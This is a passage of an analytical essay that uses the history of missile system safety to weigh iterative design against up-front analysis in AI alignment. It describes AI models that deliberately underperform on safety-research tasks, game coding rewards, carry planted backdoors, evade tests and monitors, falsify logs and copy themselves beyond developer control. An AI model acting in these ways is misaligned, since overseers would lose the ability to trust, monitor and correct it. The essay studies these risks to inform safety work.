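System safety still required learning from experience, so the claim that analysis replaced experience in the 1960s is wrong even as a description of the requirements. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook traces the discipline's founding principles to the missile specification of 1962, and one of them is to use earlier design faults to prevent the same faults from recurring. Under the 1977 version of the military standard, contractors were to draw on past experience, and the government office was responsible for supplying the historical data. In 1984 the Defense Department added a requirement to record safety findings as lessons learned. Under the Safety Agency's current objectives, these lessons go into data banks, design handbooks and specifications for the next project.

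Leveson includes the same duty in her list of what contracts required. When she writes of analysis "rather than past experience", she also says that learning from experience is essential to all engineering. She thinks technology now changes too quickly for enough experience to build up, but that is a reason to add analysis where the record is short while still learning from the record.

Under fly-fix-fly, the lessons of an accident were applied mainly to other machines of the same type. Under the system safety rules, designers of different machines were also supposed to learn from the accident, and to look for hazards that had not yet caused one. Studying accidents and looking for new hazards also depend on each other. An analyst who has read accident reports knows that people install plugs backwards and take the wrong wrench, and is more likely to look for such mistakes in a new design.

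Engineers who study only past problems can miss new ones. In 1999, a Titan IV rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of $800 million for the satellite and $433 million for the launcher. According to Leveson, the program's risk analysis had considered only problems from earlier launches. It rated the preparation of certain software values as low risk because that step had never caused trouble, but the step was critical to the loss.

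She adds that the Titan office had cut back its system safety work because managers thought they no longer needed it, as had happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She may well be right in both cases. But if every accident after 1962 is blamed on a lapse from system safety and every year without one is counted as a success, no record could count against claim 6. A fair test would count the accidents in every program that adopted system safety, including programs that later neglected it.

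## How the story is used in arguments about AI alignment

An AI model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking its work. Developers can't write this into a model as they would a rule in ordinary software. Instead, they use iterative design: they train the model, look for bad behavior, adjust the training and try again. Researchers disagree about whether this will be enough. Some expect developers to find enough faults in each generation of models to make the next one safe. Others think a sufficiently capable model could do irreversible harm the first time something went seriously wrong, so developers would need to get alignment largely right before building it.

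Whether iterative design is enough affects what safety researchers should work on. If it is enough, companies will do most of it anyway, because customers complain about faults and engineers fix them. Some researchers conclude that they should concentrate on the cases where iterative design fails. Others reply that it can work more or less well, and that extra research could decide the outcome if alignment is only moderately hard.

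Few people who write about AI seem to tell the missile story, though its account of experts giving up iterative design for something better appears highly relevant to this dispute.

### Who uses the missile story

The clearest use of the phrase is in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which is about self-driving cars. An antipattern is a common solution that doesn't work. The paper applies the term to the argument that a car must be safe because its makers have fixed the faults found on the road. For that argument to be credible, the makers would have to find the true cause of nearly every failure, which is especially hard to confirm when the fix is to retrain a model. They would also have to show that they had already found most of the faults and that their fixes had not introduced new ones.

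Rare faults are especially hard to find through testing. If a car has 1,000 different faults and each appears once in 10 million miles on average, a million miles of driving will reveal only about 95 of them. These objections apply to chatbots as well as cars, and they hold regardless of what happened to any missile.

Writers on AI use Leveson's engineering much more often than her history. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI without mentioning Atlas, Minuteman or fly-fix-fly. His examples are more recent failures, such as fatal crashes of a Tesla and an Uber test car, the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of benefit fraud.

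Dobbe (2025) comes closer to the argument against fly-fix-fly in a later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He objects that developers take a finished model as given and add filters and further training to improve its outputs. He thinks this may make the model more reliable but cannot make it safe, because safety also depends on the people and organizations that use it. But he doesn't reject learning from failure. His earlier chapter recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems.

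Other authors also borrow from safety engineering. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) adapts two methods of analysis to machine learning. The first is to list the ways each component or step can fail. The second, which Leveson developed, is to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback across a whole organization. *Safety Engineering*, part of an AI safety textbook, draws its general lessons from airplanes and nuclear power plants. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, uses her diagrams to work out how people might lose control of AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites at least eight of her works, including *Safety III*, which contains the missile story.

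Leveson herself gave a related warning in a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, urging the designers of future nuclear command systems to resist new and untrustworthy engineering techniques. AI could fit that description, though she doesn't name it in the warning.

Safety engineering also appeals to people who are optimistic about alignment, so an admirer of system safety can be on either side of the dispute about iterative design. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that adopting the best practices of other engineering fields would be enough, and that rejecting them was a very dumb mistake. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to him.

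### The case for building and correcting

The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth.

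These are good reasons to expect the next model to resemble the last one, but weaker reasons to expect developers to notice its faults, since a hidden fault could survive many small steps. Garriga-Alonso is also optimistic because models learn a good deal about human values from the text people have written.

Researchers also get more practice by deliberately making models misaligned, so that they can study the problem and test remedies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, favors this approach and calls such models "model organisms". The experiments resemble the ground tests of the missile programs, because a failure does little harm and the experimenters know what they are looking for.

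Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, is the most detailed plan of this kind. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for the first models that can do the work of human experts in important fields, and it has these steps:

1. Train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Audit it at several points with many different methods, including studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior.
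3. If there is a warning sign, find the approximate cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, make a change and try again.
5. Repeat until the warning signs stop, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.
6. Release the model gradually, monitor it, and return to the search for causes if new signs appear.

Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that the model was getting credit for coding tasks without properly doing them, and it partly corrected this by changing the training.

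Anthropic acknowledges that the plan largely gives up on strong, principled arguments that a model is safe, and that each round of correction adds some risk that a model will eventually pass the tests by evading them. With excellent versions of all the tests, developers might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

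Even if the tests never get worse, a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the success that follows, because it suggests that few attempts produce an aligned model. Suppose half of all attempts do, aligned models always pass, and the tests catch 95 percent of misaligned ones. About 5 percent of the models that pass will then be misaligned. If only one attempt in ten produces an aligned model, it will take about seven attempts on average to get a pass, and almost a third of the models that pass will be misaligned.

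Anthropic also expects the plan to become unreliable once models are far better than people at reasoning, and hopes that earlier models will by then be doing much of the safety research. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, doubts this help will come in time. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that companies will already have put powerful AI into widespread use by the time it can do expert safety research unaided. He also points out that aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate about a hundredfold, and that AI developers don't have that long. Even so, he wants them to put more effort into detecting dangerous behavior than into preventing it.

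### The case that one failure could be final

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that advanced AI might kill everyone. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he uses the example of space probes to answer those who favor an iterative approach. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI vastly more capable than people. He and Nate Soares also argued against building it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

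NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software corrections by radio. In November 1982, six years after it landed on Mars, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that the means of correcting mistakes can itself break. For Anthropic's plan, the equivalent would be a model that disabled its monitoring or interfered with its retraining.

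His second probe, Mars Observer, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought fuel and oxidizer had probably leaked into its pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had tested the spacecraft on the ground, but those tests did not reproduce 11 months in space.

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, to answer people who say that developers will get many tries. French soldiers could lose individual fights and learn from them, but France could not fight the 1940 campaign again after losing it. He argues that developers will likewise be able to correct many small mistakes but will not get a second chance at the project as a whole. They can safely experiment only on models too weak to kill everyone, and he doubts that such models will reveal how a much stronger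 one would behave. He compares relying on these experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

These examples show that careful people can miss a fatal fault when their tests differ from real use. Yudkowsky chose cases that had failed, so they can't show how often this happens. A commenter on his essay replied that the real disagreement must be about how much of what developers learn from weaker models will apply to stronger ones. The space probe examples can't be used to estimate that.

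The two sides disagree less on this than their slogans suggest. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also expect the hardest problems to come with models much more capable than people.

### The analogy as premises

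Iterative design needs three things to be true:

- Developers can see the failures.
- They can survive them.
- They can find the causes.

Anyone who wants to replace iterative design with the method in the missile story must also assume that analysis can substitute for trials. Apart from the danger of an unwanted launch, the missiles met the three conditions for iterative design better than the story suggests, so they are weaker evidence for that assumption.

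Failures of AI models can be much less obvious than most missile failures in flight, like an Atlas exploding. Some missile faults were harder to see, though, such as those in silo equipment that flights from an open pad never tested.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor. The model behaved badly only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove the backdoor, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably see nothing wrong. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces one.

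Other failures would appear only when testers compared results under different instructions. Suppose a model completed 16 percent of its coding tasks when they were described as ordinary work, but only 10 percent when they were described as safety research. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need roughly 500 under each description to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Someone would also have to suspect a difference before designing the test.

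The model's behavior was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. That makes the model's motives less alarming, but the failure no easier to detect. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that there were essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The OpenAI case is consistent with that claim if "thorough" testing includes the kind of careful comparison that revealed the problem.

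The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, to which 96 experts contributed, concluded that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, as Dobbe notes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to become especially likely when models overtake people, partly because, according to Transformer, such models will have many more actions open to them, including ways of hiding what they do.

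The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove that the bumpers work. It is weak evidence if the main reason is that models have not been capable enough to cause one, and developers are trying to make each new model more capable.

The Air Force survived every missile explosion, and the four Atlas F explosions in operational silos injured no one. It might not have survived an inadvertent launch at the Soviet Union. The missile story combines these two dangers, but only the second resembles the failure Yudkowsky fears.

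Garriga-Alonso is right that AI developers have survived their failures so far, but a short record can't rule out a large risk. If a company released 30 models without a catastrophe, the risk of one from each model could still be almost 1 in 10, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That calculation also assumes the models were equally dangerous, which is probably false if some were more capable than others.

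Barak thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. He compares it to Kim Jong Un, a nuclear-armed leader he calls one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. The comparison is reassuring only if other powers remain strong enough to restrain the superintelligence, as they have restrained North Korea.

The Atlas engineers could usually tell from flight data which part had failed, and could then replace it while leaving most of the missile unchanged. An AI model has no such parts, although Anthropic expects that in easy cases a developer might only have to remove some badly labeled training data to fix a problem.

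Anthropic's plan requires only an approximate cause of the behavior. Developers would look through training records, test earlier versions of the model and try to trace the behavior to particular data. This may be enough to choose a better training method, but it is harder to know that the new method has removed the fault, because retraining can change the model in many ways at once. Critics of iterative design give the example of an executive who rewards programmers for reducing error messages, which they could do by making the software fail silently.

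Minuteman's reviewers could analyze the missile by reading its design and asking the designers what each circuit was for. AI developers can't analyze a model this way, because its internal workings came from training and nobody chose them individually. Anthropic expects understanding of early human-level models to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, and doubts that theory will soon predict whether an attempt at alignment will succeed.

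Even if iterative design is bound to fail, analysis may not succeed either. Yudkowsky argues that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that confers immortality. A good engineer would refuse, he says, because science has no adequate theory of how such a virus would work. Dobbe argues more moderately that many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler systems than general-purpose AI.

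Analysis is more promising for the equipment and people around a model. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a company sees what its model is doing mainly through logs. If the model falsifies the logs, or a copy of it runs somewhere else, the company can't see what it is doing. An analyst can find that weakness without understanding the model's internals, much as an analyst could have found out what the "nonessential" circuit in an Atlas F silo powered.

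### What each historical claim would support

| Claim | Its use in the AI argument | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineers developed the early missiles by fly-fix-fly | The missiles were a fair trial of iterative design | Their losses came from a mixture of calculation, ground tests and flights |
| 2. Missile losses led the Air Force to system safety | Experts learned from experience that iterative design was inadequate | They may have feared an unwanted launch instead, which is closer to the worry about AI |
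| 3. The Air Force withdrew Atlas F mainly because it was unsafe | Faults found late can cost developers the whole product | The point about late corrections needs another example |
| 4. Minuteman's engineers designed safety in from the start | Developers can make a new and dangerous machine safe before they use it | Analysis may still help, but perhaps only as a check on a nearly finished design |
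| 5. The Air Force and its contractors then gave up trial and error | Analysis can replace trials | Developers need both, and must decide which trials are safe to run |
| 6. The new method prevented accidents | AI developers who adopt it will prevent disasters | The advice has to rest on particular hazards that analysts caught, without a proven overall record |

The case against iterative design is only slightly weaker without claim 2. An air force that turned to analysis because it could not accept even one unwanted launch is a better precedent for that case than one that changed its mind after losing several missiles. Claim 5 matters more to the practical advice. If the Minuteman engineers still needed test flights, their example gives AI developers no reason to stop experimenting, though it may give them a reason to choose their experiments more carefully.

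### Failures that nobody can correct

The central argument against iterative design is that a design can't be corrected after a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it. This is true whatever the Air Force did in the 1960s, so the argument doesn't depend on any of the six claims. The Fletcher Committee could reason this way about missiles before any Atlas F had exploded in an operational silo. History also can't provide a direct example of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

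The argument doesn't require a sudden disaster either. Developers might need ten corrections but have time for only five before some harmful change became permanent. Slower progress would give them more attempts, which would help as long as the problem did not keep changing as models improved.

It remains uncertain whether an AI model could cause such a failure, how soon, and how much developers could learn beforehand from models that could not cause one. These are questions about AI, so disproving the whole missile story would not show that iterative design is safe.

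### What could replace the failure rates of parts

Boeing's engineers could put numbers into a fault tree because they had records of how often electronic parts failed. A fault tree for AI might have "a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control" at the top. Three conditions might appear below it, joined by AND because all of them must occur: the model attempts it, the monitors miss the attempt, and the network's security fails. Engineers may have useful data on network security, but there is no handbook of failure rates for the other two conditions.

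Tests could be used to estimate how often a model misbehaves. But Boeing relied on data from similar parts, and successive models may not be similar enough for data from one to apply to the next. A more capable model might also recognize a test and behave better during it, a problem that doesn't arise with electronic parts.

For the monitors, Anthropic proposes that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past every test. The share of models that got through would be a kind of failure rate. But it would apply only to the sorts of misalignment the researchers had thought of, and Anthropic accepts that if the researchers couldn't beat the tests, that would be only limited evidence of safety.

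Anton Troynikov suggests limiting quantities that engineers can measure, such as the computing power or electricity available to a model. These limits could be reliable even if nobody could predict the model's behavior. Developers would still have to know how much harm a model could do within the limit, and that amount could change with the next model.

Even good failure rates would be misleading if the safeguards failed together. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even if a single shared weakness defeats all ten in only 1 percent of cases, the total risk is about 1 percent, or 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

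Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many of their weaknesses. Boeing had already warned its analysts not to treat the two sides of an AND gate as independent when the same fault appeared on both. Running many copies of a model doesn't help, because the copies all have the same weaknesses.

Someone would also have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety lacks agreed thresholds, which lets companies use the language of safety engineering without meeting its standards. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

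Failure rates come from experience. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists the investigation of failures and near misses among the methods of reliability engineering. Boeing could calculate the risk of an accident that had never happened because its parts had already failed many times in less dangerous ways. An AI developer who wanted comparable numbers would first have to collect a long record of failures.

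Part failure rates may also be the wrong thing to look for. Boeing's analysts assumed that faults occurred at random and excluded human intervention. A model that behaves well only when observed is more like the maintenance worker the Fletcher Committee feared, who might learn the launch codes and fire a squadron. Records of part failures could not have measured that risk of unauthorized launch. The committee's main remedy for Minuteman's weaknesses was a second lock. An AI developer could similarly require approval from outside the model before giving it access to anything dangerous, without first estimating how likely the model was to misuse that access.
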